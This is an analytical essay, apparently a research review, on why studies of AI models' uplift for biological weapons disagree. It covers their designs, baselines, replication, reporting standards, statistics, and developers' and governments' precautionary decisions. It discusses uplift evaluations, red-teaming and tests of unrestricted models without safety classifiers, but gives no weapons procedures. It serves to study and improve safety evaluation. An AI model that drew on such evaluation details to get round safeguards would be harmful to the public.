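Extra time could narrow the gap if people without a model eventually find the same material, or widen it if people with a model keep improving. There is evidence of both. Anthropic's experts who had only the internet scored higher with four days than with two. In Zhang and colleagues' study, extra time mostly helped the people with models, although their scores on the long virology task fell slightly as they spent more time on it.

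The difference may depend on the type of task. Someone may be unable to answer a hard multiple-choice question however long they search, but a patient expert can look up the many parts of a protocol one by one. This would help explain why RAND's teams, who had seven weeks to write a plan, gained nothing from a model. It would not explain the laboratory trial, where people had eight weeks and the group with the model led early in several tasks but did not complete more sequences. The five-hour limit in OpenAI's study probably mattered little, since almost everyone finished in time.

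Participants' training and experience with models also varied. OpenAI's participants could practise and ask its staff questions, and the laboratory trial gave everyone four hours of exercises. Zhang and colleagues' participants were novices in biology, but some were expert red-teamers, who had experience probing models for dangerous behaviour. If skill with models is what matters, the "novices" in different studies were not comparable.

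An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that someone who had never used generative AI would show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning. The studies offer little support for this. OpenAI found no effect of previous experience with language models on accuracy. In the laboratory trial, neither previous experience nor heavier use clearly predicted who benefited at cell culture. But these measures are crude and may miss some skills. For example, about 40% of the laboratory participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although judging cells by eye was one of the main difficulties.

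The studies paid participants differently, which is easy to overlook. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) warns that proper incentives may dramatically affect performance. Zhang and colleagues paid a flat hourly wage, which may have exaggerated uplift by giving people without a model little reason to keep trying. The laboratory participants got hourly pay plus a bonus for completing the protocol. A real attacker would presumably care more about the result than either group.

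### An internet that now includes AI

In 2023, people searching the internet found pages written mostly by other people. Search engines now put AI-written answers above the results, and many of the pages they list also contain text from language models. An internet-only group that can see this material already has some of the help the study is meant to measure.

AI search answers can greatly reduce the measured benefit of a model if the internet-only group sees them. Suppose 5% of people without a model succeed and 17% of people with one do, much as in Zhang and colleagues' study. If a quarter of the internet-only group gets the full benefit of a model through AI search answers, that group's success rate rises to 8% and the risk ratio falls from 3.4 to about 2.1, even though the model is just as useful as before.

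Participants can also break the rules. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that people in a drug trial can rarely get the drug elsewhere, but anyone in an internet-only group can open a chatbot at home. People who know each other may also pass on what a model told them. Rewarding good answers would make participants behave more like real attackers, but it would also give them more reason to cheat. Paskov and colleagues report ways to limit the problem, including locked-down laptops, separate schedules and an amnesty after the study for people who admit breaking the rules.

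OpenAI, Zhang and colleagues and the laboratory trial all barred their internet-only groups from using AI, and OpenAI also had a proctor watch the experts' screens. Amazon gave its internet-only participants a "traditional search engine", but Gupta and colleagues do not mention blocking AI summaries. If participants could see those summaries, the measured uplift would have been smaller. For the other studies, the shifting baseline explains little of the disagreement so far.

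Blocking AI for the comparison group will cause more trouble in future studies, because fewer and fewer people use the internet without it. An internet without AI is still the right baseline for measuring how much language models as a whole have changed what a novice can do. But to learn what one new model adds, researchers would need to give the comparison group whatever AI the public already has. This second approach risks what one interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem. If each of three successive models improves success by 30% over the one before, every study will report a modest gain, while the overall success rate will have more than doubled.

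### Different rules for the same numbers

Some of the conflict comes from how results are judged rather than from the results themselves. Anthropic judged Opus 4 by the ratio between the scores of people with and without the model, which was 2.5, below the limit of 2.8. In Zhang and colleagues' study, scores rose from about 5% to over 17%, a ratio of roughly 3.4, which would have exceeded that limit. Yet people with Opus 4 gained 38 points, while people in Zhang and colleagues' study gained about 12. The smaller gain has the higher ratio because it started from a lower base.

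Amazon's rule reverses the order because it measures gains as a share of the scale. Opus 4's gain of 38% is well above the 10% threshold, and Zhang and colleagues' 12% is just above it. OpenAI's experts gained 0.88 points on a scale from 1 to 10, or 9.8% of its range, which would have fallen just short. The cell culture gain in the laboratory trial, at nearly 14 percentage points, would have been large enough but would not have met the rule's requirement for statistical significance.

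Correcting for multiple tests also changes some verdicts, but not those on the largest effects. The results for Opus 4 and for Zhang and colleagues would have passed the 0.001 threshold that OpenAI would have needed for 50 tests, but Sonnet 4's 17-point gain would not. No correction would turn the main result of the laboratory trial into a gain, because the model group did slightly worse. The choice of rule therefore explains some of the difference between "mild", "material" and "substantial", but it doesn't remove the two large gaps.

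### More differences than studies

A pooled analysis is the usual way to find out which features of a set of studies go with larger effects. Nobody appears to have published one for these studies, and with only about ten of them, it would be hard to separate the possible explanations. These include the model, its restrictions, the task, the participants' expertise, time, training, pay, the baseline and the scoring. A statistical model with these nine variables needs at least ten results to estimate all their effects, and with exactly ten it would fit any results perfectly, including random ones.

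The studies also differ in several ways at once. The two early null results, from RAND and OpenAI, both involved models from 2023 and tasks or judges from the same consultancy. In the main table, the only experts with a published gain over an internet-only group also had an unrestricted model. The largest gain came from a developer testing its own model with a rubric that outsiders can't see. More studies with the same combinations of features would make each estimate more precise without showing which feature mattered.

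Reviews of method have so far focused on how to improve and report individual trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines for this. Paskov and colleagues also recommend basing policy on several studies with complementary designs, because no single study can be definitive. This is good advice when the studies agree, since a result that holds across different tasks, participants and models is unlikely to depend on any one of them. But when studies that differ in all these ways disagree, it is impossible to identify the cause. The existing evidence can rule out model age and refusals as explanations for the gap between the results of the laboratory trial and those on Zhang and colleagues' questions. It cannot show how much of the gap comes from physical work, from having to formulate the questions, or from the participants' motivation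 and skill with models.

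## Whether any of these studies can be repeated

Repeating one study exactly would remove most of these differences, but as of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of any of the studies. Zhang and colleagues found a large gain, but they used their own tasks and measures, so their study is at most a conceptual replication of earlier findings.

Anthropic came closest to repeating a study in early 2025, when it gave the same planning task to participants from a contractor and then to its own employees. Scores roughly doubled with Claude 3.7 Sonnet both times. The gain is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the same company ran both rounds and the same consultancy marked the plans, so a fault in the rubric would have affected both. Active Site has said it will repeat its laboratory trial with newer models. If more people succeeded with a model in that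 trial, the newer models would be the likely reason, though the first result could also have been low by chance.

### What an outsider would need, and can get

| Needed | Mouton and colleagues | OpenAI | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Four scenarios, in outline only | One example out of five | Goals for all five |
| Scoring | General nine-point scale | A few sample criteria | Numerical pass marks |
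| Data | Scores for each team | Summary results, with data downloads | Group results and analysis code |
| Model version | Unnamed | Named for students only | Model families named, with two additions during the trial |
| Unrestricted model | Not used | Needed to repeat the experts' result | Needed, without safety classifiers |
| Participants | Researchers from two organisations | Vetted US citizens and permanent residents | Novices recruited by public advertisement |

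RAND's exercise is the hardest to repeat, because outsiders don't know which models it tested and don't have the full scenarios. Mouton and colleagues printed the scoring scale, but it is too general to determine a score. A 5, for example, means a plan with "several modest flaws", and the judges decided what counted as modest. A second panel could be harsher without anyone noticing. New judges could check the scoring by rating the original 15 plans, which would require only that RAND share them in confidence. Repeating the whole exercise at the same size would achieve little, because even if a model improved plans by half a point, 12 new teams would have only about a 17% chance of showing it.

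OpenAI said the students in its study used a model equivalent to gpt-4-0613, a version it sold. The experts used an unrestricted version that was available only during the experiment. Their gain is the result people dispute, and nobody can repeat it without OpenAI's help. Reanalysing it is easier because OpenAI offers data downloads. With each person's scores, an outsider could settle some of the statistical argument with Marcus without recruiting anyone.

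Participants' pay would not be a serious obstacle to repeating the study. If scores vary as much as assumed earlier, a single test of experts' average accuracy would need about 45 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.88 points. Paying all 90 people for three hours at $100 an hour, the rate Walsh reports, would cost about $27,000. OpenAI says that software and security also made the study expensive.

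The laboratory trial is the easiest to specify. Participants received a goal but no protocol, so another laboratory could repeat the trial without one, and most pass marks are measurements such as cell counts. Hong and colleagues also published their registration, statistical plan, analysis code and the program that assigned people to groups, but their data statement doesn't mention participant-level results. Some local details would still matter. For example, the pass mark for virus production was set to allow for the small amount of material participants received, so the test would be easier if a laboratory supplied more.

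Cost is a much bigger problem for this trial. Its 153 participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, a total of about 22,600 hours. A trial with 250 people per group, roughly enough to detect a doubling of the completion rate, would take about 74,000 hours. At an assumed $20 an hour, wages alone would cost about $1.5 million. A repeat at the original size would be cheaper, but its results would be hard to interpret. Hong and colleagues estimate that a trial of that size would miss a true doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks about 64% of the time. At that rate, two such trials would both miss it about 41% of the time.

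### Secrecy and control over access

OpenAI withholds its tasks and rubrics because they could spread dangerous knowledge. It has the same concern about participants, since each repetition of the study teaches another group something about creating biological threats. OpenAI took this into account when it limited the study to 100 people, all of whom passed a criminal background check and signed a non-disclosure agreement. The caution is reasonable, but it conflicts with the need for larger samples.

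In its general guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government department ISED asks evaluators to document their metrics, datasets and protocols transparently. Documenting a weapons test in full could be dangerous, so the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) divides the details of biological evaluations into three levels. The public would learn about the participants, the models tested, example tasks and the method of analysis. Trusted networks would also see complete threat models and in-depth methods. Private datasets and specific weaknesses in a model would stay confidential. A direct replication needs the in-depth methods, so only organisations inside a trusted network could attempt one.

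Outsiders can sometimes get that kind of access. SecureBio, for example, assesses models before release and has published reports on them independently of the developers. But the developer has to grant access, and it has little reason to help with a study that might show its model is more dangerous than it claimed.

Developers also change and withdraw models, so a team repeating a study from 2023 may find that the original model is no longer available. Published weights avoid this problem because anyone with a copy can run the same model indefinitely. Meta's planning trial with Llama 3 would therefore be a good candidate for replication, but Meta published no scores to compare with a new result.

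### A standard for reporting

If outsiders can't repeat an evaluation, they can at least check how the developer ran it, provided the developer gives enough detail. Researchers at METR, SecureBio, GovAI and Stanford, with advice from 23 outside experts, wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)* to set out what a developer should disclose about its chemical and biological tests. It has 28 criteria in six categories:

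- the threat the test relates to, and what scores would count for or against a dangerous capability
- how the test was built and marked
- which version of the model was tested, with which safeguards, and how the testers got the best out of it
- the model's scores, with their uncertainty
- how people scored on the same test, or another basis for comparison
- what the developer concluded, and what evidence would have changed its mind

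Each criterion earns a full point, half a point or nothing. A developer can leave out sensitive details without losing marks if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body vouches for them in the report. The standard grades only disclosure, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it fully.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who all helped write the standard, applied it to three reports from spring 2025, chosen because they were among the most detailed available. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so only 23 count. Of these, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. The reports met fewer criteria for any single test. For the tests they covered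 best, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria, Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19, and OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

Someone who repeats a test without knowing which version was used could reach a different conclusion about the same models. OpenAI used a version of a virology test with one correct choice per question and reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. When SecureBio ran a harder version, in which a model had to pick every correct statement, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

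The grades are little help in judging uplift studies, because the first version of the standard covers only tests that models take by themselves. An appendix gives preliminary advice on trials with people. It recommends that researchers explain how they chose the task, recruited participants and defined "novice", and what their sample was too small to show. Anthropic's published accounts of its planning trials would do poorly on several of these points.

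None of the three reports Reed and colleagues graded gave concrete conditions that would have changed the developer's conclusion. This is the most important omission when a claim is disputed, because people who never say what would change their minds can explain away any result.

### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins described this difficulty in *Changing Order* (1985). His main example was Joseph Weber, a physicist who reported in 1969 that he had detected gravitational waves far stronger than theory predicted. Other teams built detectors and found nothing. To decide who was right, physicists needed to know which detectors worked, but to know that, they first needed to know whether there were waves to detect. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. He argued that people escape it by judging an experiment competent if it gives the result they expect,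 and that social factors then help decide which side prevails.

Collins contrasted this with attempts to copy a new kind of laser. None of the laboratories he studied built a working one from written accounts alone, a finding that researchers still cite as evidence for tacit knowledge. But there was no regress, because everyone could see whether a laser worked.

Uplift studies are more like the gravitational-wave detectors. Someone who thinks models are dangerous can say that the novices in the laboratory trial used the models badly and that a competent trial would have found an effect. Hong and colleagues themselves suggest poor use as one explanation. Someone who doubts the danger can dismiss the gain that Zhang and colleagues found by saying the tasks were too easy. Either argument is circular if the only evidence for the fault is the unwelcome result.

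The philosopher Allan Franklin replied to Collins in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994). He argued that physicists had rejected Weber's claim for reasons that did not depend on whether gravitational waves existed. For example, Weber had reported signals that reached his detector and another team's at the same moment, but he had confused the time zones, and the recordings were actually about four hours apart. An analysis that finds matches between unrelated recordings is faulty whether or not the waves exist.

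Both complaints about uplift studies can be checked the same way. If poor use of the models had hidden a large effect in the laboratory, people who used them more might have done better, but they did not clearly do better at cell culture (odds ratio 1.39, 95% interval 0.71 to 2.73). The wrong answers about cloning were also the models' errors rather than the users'. Poor use is still a plausible part of the explanation, because models working alone often outscored the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study.

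Even experts got only 22% of the virology questions right, so the complaint that the tasks were easy is wrong in its simplest form. Critics can still object that the questions were easy to give to a model because experts had already worded them.

Another reply to Collins is that judging an experiment partly by its result can be rational. Suppose two people each think there is a 70% chance that a trial is sound. A sound trial misses real uplift 10% of the time, and an unsound one misses it 90% of the time. If there is no uplift, either kind finds nothing 95% of the time. One person is 90% sure that the model helps, the other only 10% sure, and the trial finds nothing:

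| Belief | Expects uplift | Doubts uplift |
|---|---|---|
| The model helps, before the trial | 90% | 10% |
| The model helps, after it | 76% | 4% |
| The trial was sound, before its result | 70% | 70% |
| The trial was sound, after its result | 32% | 68% |

Both people have followed the rules of probability, yet the first now thinks the trial was probably faulty and the second still trusts it. They would disagree less if they had beforehand had better grounds for trusting the trial. If both had been 95% sure it was sound, the first person's belief that the model helps would have fallen to 57%, and a second independent trial with the same result would have lowered it to 16%.

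### Testing the test

Both sides would have more reason to trust a study that had been shown to detect an effect they already accept. A laboratory trial could include a third group with an expert tutor, who would almost certainly help. If the tutored novices did no better than the internet-only group, the trial could not detect even that help, so finding no benefit from the model would mean little. The groups can be fairly small because the effect of tutoring should be large. If tutoring raised the completion rate from 6.6% to 30%, about 50 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

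Positive results need the opposite check. Researchers could take plans written without a model, reword them in a chatbot's style without adding information, and send both versions to the graders. If the reworded plans scored higher, some of the gain in studies like Anthropic's would come from style.

Existing studies happen to include a few checks of whether their tasks can reveal differences in ability. In the laboratory trial's internet-only group, people who did better on a reasoning test also did better at cell culture, so that task could reveal a difference. In OpenAI's study, experts without a model should have easily beaten students without one, but their lead was apparently small on two of the five tasks, so those tasks may be less able to reveal differences.

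Calibration does not fully solve the regress. Physicists tested their detectors with artificial pulses, but Weber could reply that real waves might not resemble those pulses. Similarly, a trial could detect a tutor's help and still miss a chatbot's, because a tutor notices mistakes that a novice would never think to ask about. Both sides therefore have to accept the calibration, and say what they would conclude from each possible outcome, before they see the results.

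Active Site took a step in this direction by collecting forecasts of the completion rates from experts and skilled forecasters. But forecasting a completion rate does not commit anyone to a view about the danger if the forecast turns out to be wrong. Staff from RAND, SecureBio and several AI companies also helped with the trial, but they published no agreement about what a null result would mean.

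### Working with the other side

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together, often with a neutral mediator. The psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez did this after getting contradictory results on setting goals at work. Latham had found that people performed equally well whether they helped choose a goal or a manager assigned it, while Erez had found that people with assigned goals did much worse. With Edwin Locke as mediator, they listed the differences between their procedures and tested them in four joint experiments, which they published in 1988 as *Resolving Scientific Disputes by the Joint Design of Crucial Experiments by the Antagonists*.

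The results differed mainly because Latham's experimenters had given people a reason for the assigned goal, while Erez's had only told them what it was. Neither side had thought this detail important. When people received a reason, assigned goals worked about as well as goals they had helped to choose. Both original results were right, but arguing over the published papers would not have shown why. The uplift studies also differ in many procedural details, such as training, pay and the wording of tasks.

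Researchers can sometimes resolve a disagreement by sharing data they already have. Daniel Kahneman had found that day-to-day happiness stopped rising above an income of about $75,000, and Matthew Killingsworth had found that it kept rising. In *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (2023), they reanalysed Killingsworth's data with Barbara Mellers as mediator. They found that happiness levelled off only among the least happy people, and that Kahneman's original questions had poorly measured differences among happy people. RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic could try something similar by having a joint panel re-mark the plans and answers from their studies under a confidentiality agreement. This would not expose new volunteers to dangerous information or require the original models.

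Nobody appears to have published an adversarial collaboration on biological uplift, and agreeing on a test in advance does not guarantee that anyone will concede. In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published a test of two theories of consciousness in *Nature*. It had 256 participants and tested predictions that supporters of both theories had approved. The results contradicted important predictions of each theory. Leading supporters on both sides kept their views, but they had to explain why predictions they had endorsed in writing had failed.

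## How companies and governments decided while the evidence conflicted

Developers had to decide whether to release models, and with which safeguards, before anyone had agreed on a decisive test. In 2024, RAND and OpenAI looked for evidence that models were dangerous. RAND concluded that the models available then could not help plan an attack, and OpenAI reported at most a mild uplift. From May 2025, leading developers instead asked whether they could rule the danger out, and added safeguards when they could not.

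An inconclusive study leads to opposite decisions depending on what the decision-maker wants proven. The laboratory trial of 153 novices did not show that models help people complete the core tasks, but it did not rule out a doubling of their success rate either. Someone who wants proof of danger would do nothing in response, while someone who wants proof of safety would add safeguards.

### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

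Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether the model needed them, but "could not rule out the need". Anthropic said in its announcement that its policy required stricter safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below it. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky".

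Much of the evidence compared Opus 4 with other models. Opus 4 clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some proxy tasks for weapons work, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. In the planning trial, people with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet. Anthropic judged that the smaller Sonnet 4 had also improved, but not enough to approach the threshold.

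These results were only part of the reason for the decision. Anthropic had already decided, after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, to apply stronger protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted the protections working before it needed them and expected to refine them in use. The use of ASL-3 is therefore weak evidence about Opus 4 itself, since Anthropic would probably have applied the safeguards even if people using the model had scored lower.

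Safeguards that proved unnecessary would also have done fairly little harm. The main new safeguard affecting users was a set of filters that blocked a narrow range of content about biological weapons. Anthropic expected the filters to block some legitimate questions by mistake and to add moderately to its computing costs. It said it might remove them if further testing showed that the model didn't need them.

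Anthropic was more definite about the next level up, saying it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 safeguards on Opus 4. The newsletter Obsolete objected that the company's policy did not publicly define ASL-4, even though Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define it by the time the company reached ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated because a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Even so, outsiders can't judge Anthropic's claim unless they know exactly what it ruled out.

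### OpenAI's "High" rating for ChatGPT agent

OpenAI described its approach in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), a month before having to apply it. The company rejected waiting to see whether a biological attack happened before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. It conceded that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon.

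In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code, and rated its biological and chemical capability as High. That rating is for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this and calls the rating precautionary. OpenAI argued that its previous models were already close to High, and that several improvements could together push a model over the threshold even if each looked minor.

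That argument helps avoid a real mistake. A company that compares each model only with the one before may never find an improvement large enough to count, even if the improvements add up to a large one. But OpenAI gave no number for the threshold, so readers can't tell how close the cusp was to it or how far the new model had moved.

ChatGPT agent's test results were uneven. It scored no higher than earlier models on 350 virology questions. It was better than those models at finding errors in laboratory protocols, but scored below the median expert's 42%. It correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, while o3 had averaged 1.5. SecureBio, which ran that test, had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so a different model with about the same ability as o3 might also have scored higher.

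Seven experts each spent three to five hours with an unrestricted version of the model. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers moving in from other fields, but it also gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. Like most of the tests, this exercise did not measure uplift, which is how much more people can do with the model than without it.

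Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that the company could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but that releasing it without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The headline of Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) presented this precaution as a finding, although the article says only that the model "might" raise the risk. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for giving the rating without definitive evidence and recommended that other developers do the same.

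OpenAI used almost the same wording when it rated gpt-5-thinking High. Google DeepMind also added safeguards in 2025, after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early-warning alert for chemical and biological risk.

### Anthropic's two thresholds in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic treated its most capable models as having reached the first of its two new thresholds, CB-1, which concerns help with known weapons, but not the second, CB-2, which concerns help with new ones. In July, for example, it rated Claude Opus 5 this way.

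Anthropic presumes that its most capable models have reached CB-1, but it does not apply that rating to all its models. In June, it judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, would give limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, though it acknowledged some uncertainty.

In June, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. It admitted that this was much less clear than for previous models.

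That verdict depended on the wording of the threshold, which Anthropic had recently changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the change, CB-2 had previously covered help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new wording, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but a model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers seems to fit the old description more easily than the new one. The revision may therefore have affected the verdict even if Anthropic had always meant the stricter version.

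The evidence for staying below CB-2 also consists largely of failures to find a capability. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the public case for Claude Mythos 5.1, found that the case depended mostly on human testers, who had seen the model fall short in strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. These failures are informative, but other testers might have got more out of the model, just as a larger trial might find an effect that a small one missed.

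As hugobowne notes, Anthropic's policy since February 2026 has relied less on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. This approach suits mixed evidence better, but it makes decisions harder to predict or check. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model under ASL-3 but thought the process behind such decisions was breaking down.

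### How official reviews used the studies

Official bodies have also drawn different conclusions. In January 2024, the US national commission on biotechnology saw no significant increase in risk. The European Union, New York and California have since required developers to test their models or report on the tests, but requiring tests does not settle how much uplift is too much.

The most prominent official summary is the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called the evidence on biological weapons "limited and contested" and noted that many studies lacked peer review or independent replication. The next full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), calls the evidence of real-world uplift mixed. It cites Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4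 as showing substantial assistance, and describes earlier studies, evidently RAND's and OpenAI's, as finding little or no effect.

The 2026 edition discounts the earlier studies because they were small, may have had unrepresentative participants, and quickly became outdated. The last reason is the best. Anthropic's groups of 8 to 10 people were much smaller than OpenAI's groups of 25, so sample size alone can't justify trusting the newer result more. A stronger defence of Anthropic's result is that the effect was large enough to be detected in small groups. The review also calls Anthropic's study "real-world", although participants only wrote plans. It adds that larger studies are needed to confirm the recent findings.

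The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report mentions an uplift study, funded by the Frontier Model Forum, whose results were not yet available. Active Site published its laboratory results the month the review came out, so governments that relied on the review had a summary that left out the largest laboratory trial. The review does cite experts who argue that novices would still struggle to get equipment and regulated materials and to carry out complex procedures. It leaves the decision to governments and makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes on its web page about the review, *International AI safety report 2026*.

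### What forecasters made of the evidence

Someone still has to estimate the chance of catastrophe from a trial result or a test score. For its 2025 paper *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) to estimate the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose.

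The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if a model could match the best of several teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants expected a model to do this after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that o3 had done it by April 2025.

The experts also thought safeguards would greatly reduce the risk. Their median estimate of the yearly risk was 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts build a particular live virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Taken at face value, that reduction of 0.85 percentage points would save at least 850 lives a year on average, so even a small probability can justify considerable expense.

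These figures are opinions about the link between a capability and a disaster, and a later survey suggests that the link is weak. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 77 people about Active Site's trial before its results were known. By then o3 had passed the virology test, so the earlier forecasts implied a risk near 1.5%, yet the median estimate was still 0.3%. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions of a disaster, which may explain some of the gap. Estimates within the later survey also varied widely, with a quarter of respondents putting the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more.

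Most respondents had expected models to help more in the laboratory than they did. The virologists' median forecast was that 40% of the model group would complete the core tasks, while the superforecasters' was 16%. The actual figure was 5.2%. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the result and one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of views narrowed considerably.

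A positive result would also have changed their estimate. When asked to imagine a repeat of the study in which 25% of participants succeeded with newer models and 5% succeeded without them, they gave a median risk of 0.7%.

### How much a null result should change a belief

Someone who expected a large uplift could reasonably have changed their mind only a little after the trial, because it had low statistical power. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues estimate that they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial would therefore have detected no effect 64% of the time if models really did double the odds, and about 95% of the time if models made no difference.

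Suppose someone thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance of such an effect. After the null result, their belief should be:

(0.5 × 0.64) / (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.40

Their belief falls only from 50% to 40%, because the null result was likely either way. The same calculation for other starting beliefs and levels of power gives:

| Power of the trial | Belief after a null result, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
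|---|---|---|---|
| 36% (a doubling of the odds) | 7% | 40% | 86% |
| 73% (a tripling of the odds) | 3% | 22% | 72% |
| 90% (the power the researchers had planned for) | 1% | 10% | 49% |

The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one. It does not prove that models are harmless, but it is still useful evidence even though it was underpowered.

The phrase "no significant difference" also leaves out that the model group did slightly worse than the internet-only group, with four successes to five. If models doubled the odds of success, that result would be less likely than a small, non-significant gain. Given these counts, someone who had thought there was a 50% chance that models doubled the odds would lower it to about 30%.

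Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, because models, tools and users' skills will all improve. They argue that policy should keep changing as new evidence comes in. But for the trial to count as a test, a null result has to lower concern at least a little.

### When a belief justifies action

What someone should do also depends on what each mistake would cost. A simple rule is to act when the probability of danger times the cost of missing it exceeds the probability of safety times the cost of a false alarm. If *p* is the probability of danger, *M* the cost of missing it and *F* the cost of a false alarm, the rule is to act when:

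*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The rule is simplified, since it assumes that acting removes the danger completely. In the invented example below, everyone has read the same trial and agrees on a 40% chance of danger. Costs are in arbitrary units:

| | Cost of missing a danger | Cost of a false alarm | Expected cost of not acting | Expected cost of acting | Acts if danger is likelier than | Verdict |
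|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health ministry | 100 | 10 | 40 | 6 | 9% | Act |
| University | 10 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 50% | Don't act |
| Developer | 10 | 20 | 4 | 12 | 67% | Don't act |

The ministry and the developer agree on the facts but reach opposite conclusions, because the ministry would be held responsible for an epidemic, while the developer would lose sales and annoy customers if the alarm were false.

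More data may not lead the ministry and the developer to agree soon. If both started at 50%, the ministry would need six null results from independent trials with 36% power to fall below its threshold of 9%. A single null result from a trial with 90% power would instead leave it at 9.5%, still just above the threshold. The developer would need much less evidence to change its mind. If a second trial with 36% power found a significant gain after the first null result, the developer's belief would rise from 40% to 83%, well above its threshold of 67%.

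The answer also depends on which action is being considered. If the ministry had to choose between banning the model and leaving it alone, the loss from a false alarm might be 200 instead of 10. Its threshold would then be 67%, so it could require filters on a model that it would not ban. This helps explain why developers could adopt safeguards on evidence that would hardly justify withdrawing a product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes a similar compromise, in which only the version for general use has extra biology safeguards.

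Critics of precaution have a good argument against the cruder rule of acting whenever nobody can rule the danger out. No trial can exclude every possible effect, and smaller trials exclude less, so under that rule a developer could never clear a model, and poor studies would count against it most heavily. Under the opposite rule, acting only on proof, a developer would benefit from poor studies because they rarely prove anything. Either rule needs a stated effect size and probability before a study can count for or against a model.

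### Accusing someone else

When Anthropic and OpenAI applied precaution to their own models, they chose the standard of proof and bore the consequences of any false alarm themselves. If a government or a rival company claims that another developer's model is dangerous, the accuser chooses the standard, but the developer suffers most of the harm if the claim is wrong.

The accused company can dispute the data by saying, for example, that the groups were too small or that the researchers tested an unrestricted version the public can't use. It can also accept all the data and dispute the standard. It might say that a failure to rule out danger is not evidence of danger, that the accuser chose its threshold after seeing the results, or that the accuser exaggerates the harm of missing a real danger because it would not bear the consequences of a false alarm. A larger trial could answer objections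 to the data but not objections to the standard.

Secrecy and legal limits make both kinds of disagreement harder to resolve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers who study AI assistance with real weapons may inadvertently break national security laws or the treaties that ban such weapons, so they often use harmless substitutes. Data on how states use AI is often classified. A government might therefore be unable to show its best evidence, and an accused developer could not lawfully run the most realistic test to clear itself.

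A precautionary rating can also be used against the developer that issues it. Some readers of the headline might have taken OpenAI's High rating as an admission that its model helps novices make weapons. If accusers could cite the rating that way, developers would have a reason to avoid such ratings.

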